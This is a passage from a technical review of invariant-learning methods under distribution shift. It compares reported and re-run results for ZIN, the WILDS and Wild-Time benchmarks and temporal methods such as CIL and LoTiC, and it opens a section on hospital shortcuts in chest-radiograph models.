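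The baselines are also inconsistent. Lin and colleagues took the ERM result on land cover from earlier work, and when they ran EIIL on house prices, its error was 0.963, more than twice what later researchers obtained.

### Re-runs by other researchers

Both papers on total variation repeat the ZIN experiments ten times each. They are independent of ZIN's authors, but their code comes from the same account, so they are not independent of each other. Both also propose methods that compete with ZIN. The table shows their results beside the originals. The 2024 re-run is from *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. The 2025 re-run, which does not include ERM, is from *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*.

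| Task and measure | Method | Original | 2024 re-run | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices: mean squared error | ERM | 0.476 | 0.441 | |
| | EIIL | 0.963 | 0.394 | 0.364 |
| | IRM, by decade | 0.446 | 0.817 | 0.459 |
| | ZIN | 0.334 | 0.429 | 0.320 |
| Smiling faces: worst accuracy | ERM | 47.6% | 62.1% | |
| | EIIL | 50.5% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| | IRM, given gender | 75.0% | 80.8% | 74.1% |
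| | ZIN, seven annotations | 67.3% | 76.2% | 60.3% |
| Land cover: test accuracy | ERM | 58.3% | 61.5% | |
| | EIIL | 64.8% | 60.4% | 66.5% |
| | ZIN, location | 66.1% | 62.2% | 65.1% |

ZIN's advantage over ERM on house prices almost disappeared in the 2024 results. ZIN's error varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.199, that the remaining difference of 0.012 means little. The 2025 result is close to the original, but without an ERM result for comparison, we can't tell how much of it is due to ZIN. The later papers also describe 15 predictors instead of 17, so the tasks may not be identical.

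On the face images, ZIN led ERM by 14 points in 2024. But ERM classified only 63.8% of its training images correctly, compared with 91.0% in the original experiment, and its results had a standard deviation of 14 points. Some of those runs probably failed to train, so the lead is weak evidence that ZIN relies less on shortcuts. ZIN's results against EIIL were also inconsistent. It led by 17 points in the original experiment and by 22 in 2024, but trailed by 12 in 2025.

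On land cover, ZIN's lead over ERM in Africa shrank from 7.8 points to 0.7, which is about one and a half standard errors. TIVA reached 52.0% and 53.9% in the re-runs, compared with the 68.3% that Tan and colleagues reported. Neither re-run includes CIL. The re-run figures may be too low, because researchers who promote a competing method have little reason to tune the older ones carefully, and the original figures may be too high.

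*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* uses the same three data sets and adds a control by giving its own method and TV-IRM the same inferred environments. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from the training objective, not the partition.

The two re-run papers also add a task in which the auxiliary variables are a poor choice by ZIN's rules. The models predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the environments are four groups defined by race and sex. The auxiliary variables are six numbers, including age, years of education and weekly working hours. All six are also inputs to the model, and several plausibly affect income directly. In the 2024 experiment, ZIN's accuracy in the worst group was 79.67% and ERM's was 79.55%. The theory predicts such a tie, because a partition computed from the model's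 own inputs adds no information. IRM reached only 79.76% with the true groups, so the task may offer little for an invariance penalty to correct.

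## The WILDS benchmark: environments defined by metadata

Koh and colleagues built WILDS with specialists in each field and ran existing methods on it, whereas the ZIN and CIL experiments tested the researchers' own new methods. The WILDS team is not entirely neutral, though, because Sagawa co-led both the benchmark and the earlier work on Group DRO.

### The ten data sets

Every example in WILDS has an input, a label and a recorded environment, which the training algorithm may use.

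| Data set | Task | Metadata that define the environment | Environments | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify the animal in a photograph | Camera trap | 323 | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in a patch of lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 5 | Accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment given to cells | Experimental batch | 51 | Accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict 128 biological activities of a molecule | Scaffold (a group of molecules with similar structure) | 120,084 | Average precision |
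| GlobalWheat | Locate the heads of wheat in a field | Session (place, time and sensor) | 47 | Accuracy, averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | 16 | Accuracy in the worst group |
| FMoW | Classify land use in a satellite image | Year and region | 16 × 5 | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from a satellite image | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
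| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a review | Reviewer | 2,586 | 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers |
| Py150 | Predict the next word or symbol in computer code | Code repository | 8,421 | Accuracy on class and method names |

Macro F1 combines the rates of missed animals and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. The number of Amazon reviewers is uncertain because the paper's overview lists 2,586 but its text gives 5,008 for the training set alone.

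In CivilComments, the same demographic groups appear in training and testing, and the aim is to do well on all of them. In the other nine data sets, the test data come from cameras, hospitals, countries or other environments that are absent from training. FMoW combines the two kinds of test. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 onwards, but both sets cover all five regions.

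### Separating the shift from ordinary difficulty

A model can do badly in a new environment because the environment is unfamiliar or because its examples are hard. Comparing accuracy in the training and test environments doesn't separate these causes. Where possible, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model after replacing part of the training set with examples from the test environments. They then compared it with the original model on the same remaining test examples.

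The two approaches give very different estimates of the gap on GlobalWheat. A model trained on European fields had an accuracy of 77.1% on new images from the same sessions and 51.2% on images from Australia and North America, a gap of 25.9 points. On one set of images from the test sessions, accuracy was 63.3% when the training set included other images from those sessions and 49.6% when it did not. So the shift accounts for about 14 points, and much of the remaining gap is probably because the test images are harder. Accuracy on one session in Maricopa, in the United States, was only 34.7% even with images from that session in the training set. The photographs from that site have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the wheat.

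The same check can also show that poor performance is not caused by a distribution shift. In New York police records of pedestrian stops, models predicting whether a person carried a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and locations. Training specifically on those groups did not help, so Koh and colleagues attributed the disparity to noisier data and left the records out of WILDS.

They made this comparison on RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap. For iWildCam and Py150, they compared test accuracy with accuracy in the training environments, which is reasonable because they had assigned cameras and repositories to the training and test sets at random. They did the same for Camelyon17, but also moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. For OGB-MolPCBA, they used a random split of the molecules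 as the reference.

The reference figures for CivilComments and Amazon are weaker. They are averages over all test examples, so the gap between the average and the worst group includes any difference in difficulty between groups. On Amazon, part of the gap is also due to chance. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every reviewer and the test set contained 50 reviews from each, the 10th percentile of measured accuracy across reviewers would still be about 64%.

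### The comparison of 2021

The table gives each method's test scores, in percent except for PovertyMap. The reference column gives ERM's score without the shift, measured as just described. For GlobalWheat, the reference should be compared with 49.6, ERM's score on the same half of the test set.

| Data set | ERM, reference | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
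| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 51.2 | | | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

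ERM, which does not use environment labels in training, scored higher in 24 of the 28 comparisons. Many of the differences are small, but IRM's score was about half of ERM's on iWildCam and just over a quarter of ERM's on RxRx1.

Three of the four exceptions are on CivilComments. The group with the lowest accuracy is a small minority of the training data, and Group DRO gives it more weight. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to the same reweighting. Their implementation of both methods samples every environment equally often, which also gives small groups more weight. The environment labels helped here by guiding the reweighting, so the result is not evidence for the invariance penalties.

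The fourth exception is CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam. That is a little over two standard errors, but the estimate comes from only three runs per method.

### Many environments with few examples

The training molecules of OGB-MolPCBA are spread over 44,930 scaffolds, averaging 7.8 molecules each. Koh and colleagues point out that CORAL and IRM were designed for environments with a fair number of examples. With few examples per environment, noise can overwhelm the penalties, as it did when Lin, Zhou and colleagues split Colored MNIST into 1,024 environments.

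Training in batches makes the problem worse. By default, a batch for CORAL or IRM contained eight examples from each of a few environments, so a 16-image batch on iWildCam covered only two cameras. CORAL compares the covariance matrices of the network's 2,048 features between those cameras. A covariance matrix estimated from eight images has a rank of at most 7, where full rank would be 2,048, so most of the difference between two such matrices is noise.

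For IRM, Koh and colleagues suspect a bias in the penalty. The usual estimator multiplies the gradients from two separate halves of a batch. If a camera has $n$ images, whose gradients have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, sampling without replacement gives this product an expected value of

$$\mu^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n-1}$$

instead of $\mu^2$. The formula is a standard result on sampling and does not appear in their paper. Once $\mu$ is near zero, the estimated penalty is negative on average, and training can lower it further by making the gradients more variable, which has nothing to do with invariance. The median camera has 194 images, so the bias is only about 0.5% of $\sigma^2$. But the largest penalty weight they tried was 1,000, which would turn it into about five times $\sigma^2$. They call for further investigation, and the effect remains a plausible guess.

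Small environments cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the methods beat ERM on Camelyon17 either, which has about 100,000 patches from each of its three training hospitals.

### Labels whose frequency differs by environment

CORAL penalizes differences in features that come from differences in prevalence, which can also lead IRM to penalize a useful feature, as with the two hospitals. Prevalence varies in some of these data sets. Each camera trap, for example, records its own mix of species, and Koh and colleagues think models learn to associate particular animals with particular places.

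The results don't fit this explanation well. By design, half the Camelyon17 patches from each hospital contain tumour, and almost every RxRx1 batch has one image of each non-control treatment. Prevalence therefore hardly differs between environments in either data set, but CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM on Camelyon17 and 1.5 below it on RxRx1. On iWildCam, where the differences in prevalence are large, CORAL scored higher than ERM.

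Koh and colleagues tried giving every species equal total weight on iWildCam, which lowered the score from 31.0 to 26.2. The mix of species still differed from camera to camera, so this was not the remedy for prevalence shift described earlier. That remedy would be hard to apply here, because reweighting cannot add species that a camera never photographed.

### Metadata that miss the problem

An environment label helps only if the unstable feature varies between the recorded environments. For Camelyon17, earlier work had found that hospitals differ mainly in the colour of the stain on their slides, so the hospital's name is informative about stain. But because the data are balanced, a hospital's typical stain has no overall link to tumour, and the invariance penalty may have little to act on. ERM fails at the test hospital, possibly because tumour tissue looks different under an unfamiliar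 stain rather than because the model relies on a shortcut in the strict sense.

Slides from the same hospital still differ in their share of tumour patches, and possibly in stain. WILDS records which slide each patch came from, but the 2021 comparison didn't use this information. The software described in WILDS's *Get started* can sample training data from groups the user chooses, so a user could try grouping patches by slide.

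The batches in RxRx1 have a different weakness. Each contains only one of four types of human cell, so two batches can differ because of the cells themselves or because of laboratory conditions, which a model should ignore. Koh and colleagues note that laboratory conditions often act through biology. For example, a richer growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does switching on certain genes. A method that removes every difference between batches would therefore also remove some of the signal.

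The paper does not discuss a theoretical objection to using scaffolds as environments in OGB-MolPCBA. A scaffold is computed from the molecule's structure, which is also the model's input, so an ideal invariance penalty would have no effect on a model that uses the whole input, as with ZIN's partitions based on $X$. The same is largely true of CivilComments, where the text itself mentions the demographic group.

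Koh and colleagues found only modest drops in accuracy for many shifts in other metadata fields. They tried shifts by date and product category on Amazon reviews, and by date and user on Yelp reviews. Fields can also interact, as on FMoW, where accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years. Wild-Time, a later benchmark, concentrates on shifts over time.

### Underfitting and overfitting

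An invariant model may do worse than ERM in familiar environments, but it should do better in new ones. On iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, IRM did much worse than ERM in both familiar and new environments. CORAL also did worse in both on RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, but on iWildCam it did worse only in familiar environments. For familiar environments, the table gives average precision on the training data for OGB-MolPCBA, and scores on new examples from the training environments for the other two data sets.

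| Data set | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 43.5 | 22.4 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 34.0 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 36.1 | 20.0 | 15.9 |

IRM scored low even on familiar data, which suggests that its penalty kept the network from learning much of what ERM learned. Koh and colleagues describe this as underfitting on OGB-MolPCBA and report that smaller penalties gave better results.

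GOOD's *Leaderboard*, from a separate benchmark for graph data, suggests that better tuning can prevent such collapses. Its results come from a wider search over hyperparameters and are averaged over ten runs. In a task on molecules that may act against HIV, with environments again based on scaffolds, ERM scored 69.6, IRM 70.2 and CORAL 70.7 when only the inputs shifted. Standard deviations across runs were above 2, so the three are about equal. IRM still failed from underfitting in one of the other settings.

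GOOD also reports a clearer gain from environment labels. DANN, which trains features that a second network cannot use to identify the environment, scored 62.4 when environments were defined by molecule size, compared with 59.2 for ERM, a difference of nearly three standard errors. DANN did no better than ERM when environments were defined by scaffold.

If a large network memorizes every training example, its loss and gradient are close to zero in all environments, so the penalties of IRM and REx vanish whether or not the network relies on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues note that reweighting methods such as Group DRO also need a training loss above zero, so they stopped training early.

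### Model selection and random seeds

Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data from environments that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, so even ERM made slight use of the metadata. They tuned the general settings for ERM, reused most of them for the other methods and then searched over a few penalty weights. This procedure may have favoured ERM.

The Camelyon17 results show how badly selection can go wrong. The table gives average accuracy over ten random seeds (different starting points and training-data orders), with the standard deviation across seeds.

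| Method | Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 93.7 ± 5.2 | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 91.6 ± 7.7 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| CORAL | 95.4 ± 3.6 | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |

The methods rank in the opposite order on the validation and test hospitals, except that IRM and CORAL tie on validation. Choosing a method by its validation result would therefore have meant picking one of the two that did worst on the test hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the hospital with the most distinctive images for the test, so results on a single, more typical hospital did not predict test performance well. For both CORAL and IRM, the search selected the smallest penalty weight available, so an even smaller one might have done better.

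The spread between seeds also limits how much a single comparison can show. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, two equally good methods with three runs each would differ by more than five points about a third of the time. With ten runs each, the number required for Camelyon17 submissions, the typical difference falls to about three points. By that standard, the difference between ERM and Group DRO could easily be chance, IRM's deficit is borderline, and only CORAL's deficit is clear.

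DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's 2020 benchmark, had already drawn attention to model selection. It covers older image collections, on which invariance methods also generally failed to improve on ERM. According to Koh and colleagues, DomainBed's models did better in new environments when researchers selected them using held-out data from the training environments rather than data from a separate environment. The WILDS results suggest the opposite. On Camelyon17, ERM models selected on a separate hospital scored 70.3% on the test hospital, compared with 65.8% for those selected on the training hospitals. On five other data sets, the two approaches differed by at most 1.2 points.

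Koh and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the number and variety of environments. DomainBed's data sets have few environments, which can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so performance on cartoons may be a poor predictor of performance on photographs. A validation set of 32 camera traps represents other camera traps much better.

Later scores are consistent with the view that settings matter more than the choice between ERM and IRM. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists both methods at 90.2% in 2023 entries with a note on hyperparameter tuning. The entries do not list what else differed from the 2021 set-up. A different network or pretraining could explain much of the 20-point rise, but IRM would still have no advantage over ERM.

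### WILDS in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 scores reflect the networks and methods of that time, but they remain comparable with newer scores because the labelled data and metrics have not changed. Version 2.0 left both as they were, and in mid-2026 the WILDS home page mentioned no later update. As of April 2025, the benchmark's code had last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

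Version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the ten data sets. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, the paper that introduced this version, tested three families of methods on these data sets and reports that all three had limited success. One makes features similar across environments, another trains the model on its own predictions, and the third pretrains on the unlabelled inputs.

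Progress on Camelyon17 came from other approaches. The table draws on Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, whose newest entries date from July 2024. The last column is based on how each method works.

| Method | Accuracy | Use of environment labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised vision transformer | 95.4% | None required |
| ContriMix | 94.6% | None required |
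| MBDG | 93.3% | Yes, to learn how images differ between hospitals |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 92.1% | None, but knowledge of the hospitals guided its design |
| LISA | 77.1% | Yes, to mix images from different hospitals |
| Fish, combined with SDG | 76.2% | Yes, to align gradients between hospitals |
| CORAL, combined with SDG | 75.2% | Yes, to align features between hospitals |

These figures need some caution because Wizwand copies them from papers with different set-ups. It even lists DenseNet-121, a different type of network, as the classifier for the vision transformer.

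Three of the four leading methods don't need the labels. In targeted augmentation, a person who knows that hospitals differ mainly in stain writes a procedure that randomly changes the stain colours of the training images, so the network learns to ignore them. ContriMix also varies the stain, but learns how to do so from the images. Pathologists had used similar colour changes before WILDS existed, so Koh and colleagues planned a separate leaderboard for general-purpose methods that aren't allowed to use them.

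MBDG (model-based domain generalization) is the exception. As Robey (2024) describes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, it first trains a network on images from the training hospitals to make an image look as if it came from another hospital. It then trains the classifier to be robust to these transformations. MBDG thus uses the environment labels to learn an augmentation. This requires the training hospitals to differ from one another in the same ways as the new hospital differs from them, but it doesn't require the link between stain and tumour to vary.

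Environment labels have also helped methods that adapt after training. ARM (adaptive risk minimization) trains on batches from one environment at a time so that it can adjust to a small batch of unlabelled images from a new one. Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)* lists the best version of ARM at 87.2% and ERM at 70.3%, in entries of the same date. ARM requires test images to be grouped by environment, but a hospital would normally know which slides are its own.

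On iWildCam, the largest gains came from bigger pretrained models. FLYP, which fine-tunes a large vision transformer with the same kind of objective as its pretraining, leads Wizwand's list *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, which has entries up to August 2023, with a macro F1 of 46.0. Model Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned models, follows with 43.3. Ordinary ERM on a large vision transformer reaches 41.4, ten points above the 2021 ERM result. None of these three methods requires camera labels. The best version of CORAL on the list scores 34.6, but probably with a smaller network. A fair test of the camera labels would add CORAL's penalty to the large transformer and compare the result with 41.4.

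## Benchmarks split by date

Timestamps are probably the easiest auxiliary variable to obtain. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests how much they help, using models trained on data from earlier years and evaluated on data from later years.

### Six tasks and their drops

The percentages in the table are ERM's accuracies, except for death in hospital, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. The paper gives conflicting dates for the first two tasks, so the table uses the dates that match the example counts.

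| Task | Training years | Test years | Training period | Later periods, average | Worst later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: gender from a school portrait | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 63.1 |
| FMoW-Time: land use from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| MIMIC-IV: readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 59.5 |
| MIMIC-IV: death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 65.8 |
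| HuffPost: topic of a news headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| arXiv: field of a preprint from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, although the paper's abstract gives 20%. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. For each data set, they ran ERM with a range of cut-off dates and kept the date that gave the largest drop. They left out a rainfall data set because its scores hardly fell, and a drug-binding data set because its scores fell abruptly rather than gradually. The benchmark therefore can't show how often the passage of time seriously lowers scores.

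To check whether later examples were simply harder, Yao and colleagues also trained on data from all periods and tested on the same later examples. Scores rose by 18 points for predicting death in hospital, 8 on HuffPost, 6 on arXiv and 4 on FMoW-Time. According to the paper's description, however, the training data included most of the test examples, which would inflate these gains. Even with this advantage, the score for predicting readmission fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. They report large gaps on every task, but this result suggests that the drop in readmission scores on later examples has some cause other than the shift.

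The main evaluation uses the fixed cut-off. A second evaluation, closer to how companies maintain models, updates the model at each timestamp in date order and tests it on the next several, such as the next ten years for Yearbook or the next three for HuffPost. The two evaluations led to mostly the same conclusions.

### Overlapping windows as environments

Yao and colleagues slid a window along the timeline and treated each position as one environment for IRM, CORAL and Group DRO. With $T$ timestamps and windows of length $L$, this gives $T - L + 1$ environments. For example, seven years of data and three-year windows give five environments: years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7.

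Overlapping the windows reduces noise but also blurs the differences between them, which the penalties depend on. If a correlation drifts steadily over the seven years, the five windows retain half of its year-to-year variance, while the noise variance in each average falls to a third. The first and last years also appear in only one window each, while the middle year appears in three. If training samples all windows equally, the data closest to the test period therefore get the least weight, as do the oldest data.

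The next table compares average scores on the later periods. Fine-tuning goes through the training data in date order, so the most recent data influence the final model most.

| Task | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| Readmission | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
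| Death in hospital | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| HuffPost | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| arXiv | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 50.3 |

The three methods that use windows beat ERM in only four of 18 comparisons, three of them on predicting death in hospital. ERM's results on that task had a standard deviation of 9 points over three runs, so even CORAL's lead of 5 points is less than one standard error. MIMIC-IV gives dates only as three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy, and the training data cover just two blocks. The paper's settings list windows three timestamps long, so it is also unclear what the environments were.

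On FMoW-Time, IRM already trailed ERM on held-out images from the training years, scoring 46.6% compared with ERM's 58.1%. It had therefore learned less than ERM even before the test period, as it had on several WILDS data sets. The benchmark also used an IRM penalty weight of 1 on every task and tuned other settings on data from the training years. IRM might do better with a better-tuned penalty.

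Yao and colleagues conclude that none of the 13 approaches they tested was consistently more robust than ERM. Across the six tasks, five different methods had the best average. Using date order helped on arXiv, where fine-tuning beat ERM by 4.4 points, or about seven standard errors, but fine-tuning scored nearly 10 points below ERM both on FMoW-Time and on predicting death in hospital.

The windows themselves made little difference. IRM with windows scored higher than the original IRM on Yearbook and arXiv and lower on the other four tasks. Replacing overlapping windows with separate ones lowered the scores of all three methods on Yearbook and raised them on FMoW-Time.

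Label frequencies also changed over time in all the data sets, so the useful features may fail the preserving condition, as the radiological finding did at the two hospitals.

### CIL on Yearbook

CIL learns features such that examples with the same features have the same average date, whatever their label. Lin, Zhou and colleagues tested it on Yearbook and report 71.22% accuracy in the worst later period, higher than any method in the Wild-Time benchmark. They took the other methods' scores from Wild-Time instead of rerunning those methods.

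| Method | Worst later period | Uses dates in training |
|---|---|---|
| CIL | 71.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | Yes |
| LISA | 68.5% | No |
| SWA | 67.9% | No |
| IRM, with windows | 64.4% | Yes |
| ERM | 63.1% | No |

LISA blends training examples that have the same label, and SWA averages a network's weights from several points in training. The CIL paper's comparison leaves out LISA, although LISA was the second-best method in the original results.

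CIL beats fine-tuning by 1.6 points, or about eight portraits in a test year of average size. That is less than the standard error of fine-tuning's average score, which is about 2 points (the standard deviation over three runs was 3.4 points). Variation between runs of CIL would add to the uncertainty, but the paper does not report it for this task. The paper states that CIL outperforms ERM by 13% and IRM by 5%. The 13% is correct as a relative difference (8.1 points), but the lead over IRM is 6.8 points, or 11%.

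CIL may not have the highest average accuracy. A second column in the comparison is labelled "ID", for in-distribution, but the scores in it that were taken from Wild-Time are averages over the later periods. If CIL's 82.89% is also such an average, it is lower than SWA's 84.25%.

Seven of the benchmark's other 12 methods also beat ERM on this data set in the worst period, including two that ignore dates. CIL's result is therefore compatible with the general finding, which is about consistency across tasks. To challenge that finding, CIL would have to do well on the other five tasks too, preferably with all methods rerun under the same conditions. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) also uses Yearbook and adds a fine-tuning step to the features learned by the benchmark's models.

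### Correlations that have not broken yet

A date split can only reveal correlations that changed during the training period. Suppose that long hair identified a girl equally well in every training year from 1930 to 1969, and that boys began to grow their hair after 1969. Hair length would fail the distinguishing condition, and every method that seeks invariance over time would keep it, even with more portraits from the same years.

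Toyota and Fukumizu's optimality proof assumes that this cannot happen. The assumption is especially doubtful for time, because the test period always lies outside the range of the training data. Yao and colleagues give an example from arXiv, where the phrase "neural network attack" was first popular in computer security and later became more common in machine learning. They suggest that an invariant relation may hold only for a limited period, so a model would need to detect when to update it.

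Other metadata might reveal unstable features that dates miss. Yearbook's portraits come from 128 schools in 27 American states, and a fashion that later spread everywhere may at first have been more common at some schools than others. Splitting the portraits by school could then show that hair length is unstable before the change is visible across dates. Nobody appears to have tested this on Yearbook.

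### Invariance over time and trend extrapolation

A model that is invariant over time uses one classifier for all dates, whereas trend extrapolation learns how the best classifier changes and predicts what it will be at a future date. If a feature matches the label in 60% of examples in the first year, 70% in the second and 80% in the third, an invariant model discards it. An extrapolating model gives it more weight, because continuing the trend gives a 90% match in the fourth year. Extrapolation is more accurate if the trend continues, but if the rate falls back to 50%, the extrapolating model is overconfident and the invariant one is unaffected.

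IRM and Group DRO use the grouping of examples but not the order of the groups, so renumbering the environments at random would leave their objectives unchanged. Extrapolation, however, depends on the order and spacing of the dates. CIL uses distances in time, but its aim is still invariance.

Yearbook shows why extrapolating trends is risky. Models trained on the earlier portraits did better on those from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, so the later photographs were in some respects closer to the training data. A linear extrapolation of the changes up to the early 1980s would have predicted the wrong direction of change.

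### Results from 2025 and 2026

An independent comparison found that methods using timestamps had no reliable advantage. The strongest recent claim of success comes from the developers of a new method.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, ran the comparison on four of the Wild-Time data sets and on two language tasks, predicting news text and summarizing news articles. They fine-tuned a model on each period in turn, which produced a series of parameter vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$. Their extrapolation method continues the latest change,

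$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They chose $\alpha$ without data from the future, by checking which value would have worked best one period earlier.

No method consistently beat the most recent model, $\theta_t$, and extrapolation did worse. When they did allow future data for choosing $\alpha$ on the summarization task, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means a step backwards would have been better. On the Wild-Time data, they also tested IRM, CORAL, Group DRO, and ERM trained on all data so far, and none was best throughout. Updating the model was clearly useful, though. On news summaries, a model last trained in January 2012 had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) about 30% higher than a model updated every month.

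These experiments extrapolate only along a straight line. Madaan and colleagues considered more flexible methods impractical for large models, partly because those methods must predict every parameter.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, address that problem with a method called LoTiC. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a small correction that depends on time:

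$$W(t) = W_0 + B\,e^{tG}A.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ stay fixed over time, and only the small square matrix $e^{tG}$ changes. Training fits $A$, $B$ and $G$ to data from past periods, and setting $t$ to a later time gives a model for that time. The next table shows error rates on future data for the smallest and largest pretrained models on each Wild-Time task.

| Task and pretrained model | ERM | Incremental fine-tuning | LoTiC |
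|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, DINOv2-B | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Yearbook, DINOv2-L | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| HuffPost, DistilBERT | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| HuffPost, LLaMA-3 | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| arXiv, DistilBERT | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| arXiv, LLaMA-3 | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

In its developers' own tests, LoTiC came first in nine of ten real-world settings, including a task on continuing news articles, though its gains on HuffPost are small. On Yearbook, the gain depends on the assumed form of the trend, which a user would have to choose correctly before seeing future data. Replacing $e^{tG}$ with a recurrent network raised the error to 12.9%, and replacing it with a general function of time raised it to 11.5%, about the same as incremental fine-tuning.

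The value of recent data also depends on the experimental set-up. With DistilBERT on arXiv, fine-tuning in date order beat ERM by 4.4 points in the Wild-Time experiments. It trailed ERM by 2.8 points in experiments by Cai and colleagues, who used a smaller sample and trained only a small set of added weights.

Large pretrained models also make a date split a weaker test of generalization to the future, because their training text may have been written during or after the test period. Switching from DistilBERT to LLaMA-3 lowered ERM's error on HuffPost by about ten points, far more than any use of timestamps did. But LLaMA-3 came out in 2024, so its training text probably covers the events of the 2016–2018 test period and may include some of the headlines.

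For tabular data, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) examines how the choice of validation data affects later performance. Practitioners often reserve the latest examples for validation, which leaves a gap between the end of the training data and deployment. The study found that splits without this gap gave better results around the deployment date. Among the splits with a gap, the one with the more biased validation set did better on the data available at training time and worse afterwards. Holding out the latest period is still a sensible way to choose a penalty weight, but it can reduce performance by more than the small gains reported for many methods. Retraining on all the data once the settings are fixed, as Yao and colleagues did, avoids the gap.

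## Clinical audits: hospital and scanner as shortcuts

WILDS and Wild-Time measure how much accuracy models lose in a new hospital or a later year. Several groups of medical researchers investigated what their models relied on. They found that hospitals and scanners leave traces throughout an image, and that some models used them to predict disease.

### How a hospital comes to predict disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

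They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A ranking that ignored the images and placed every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

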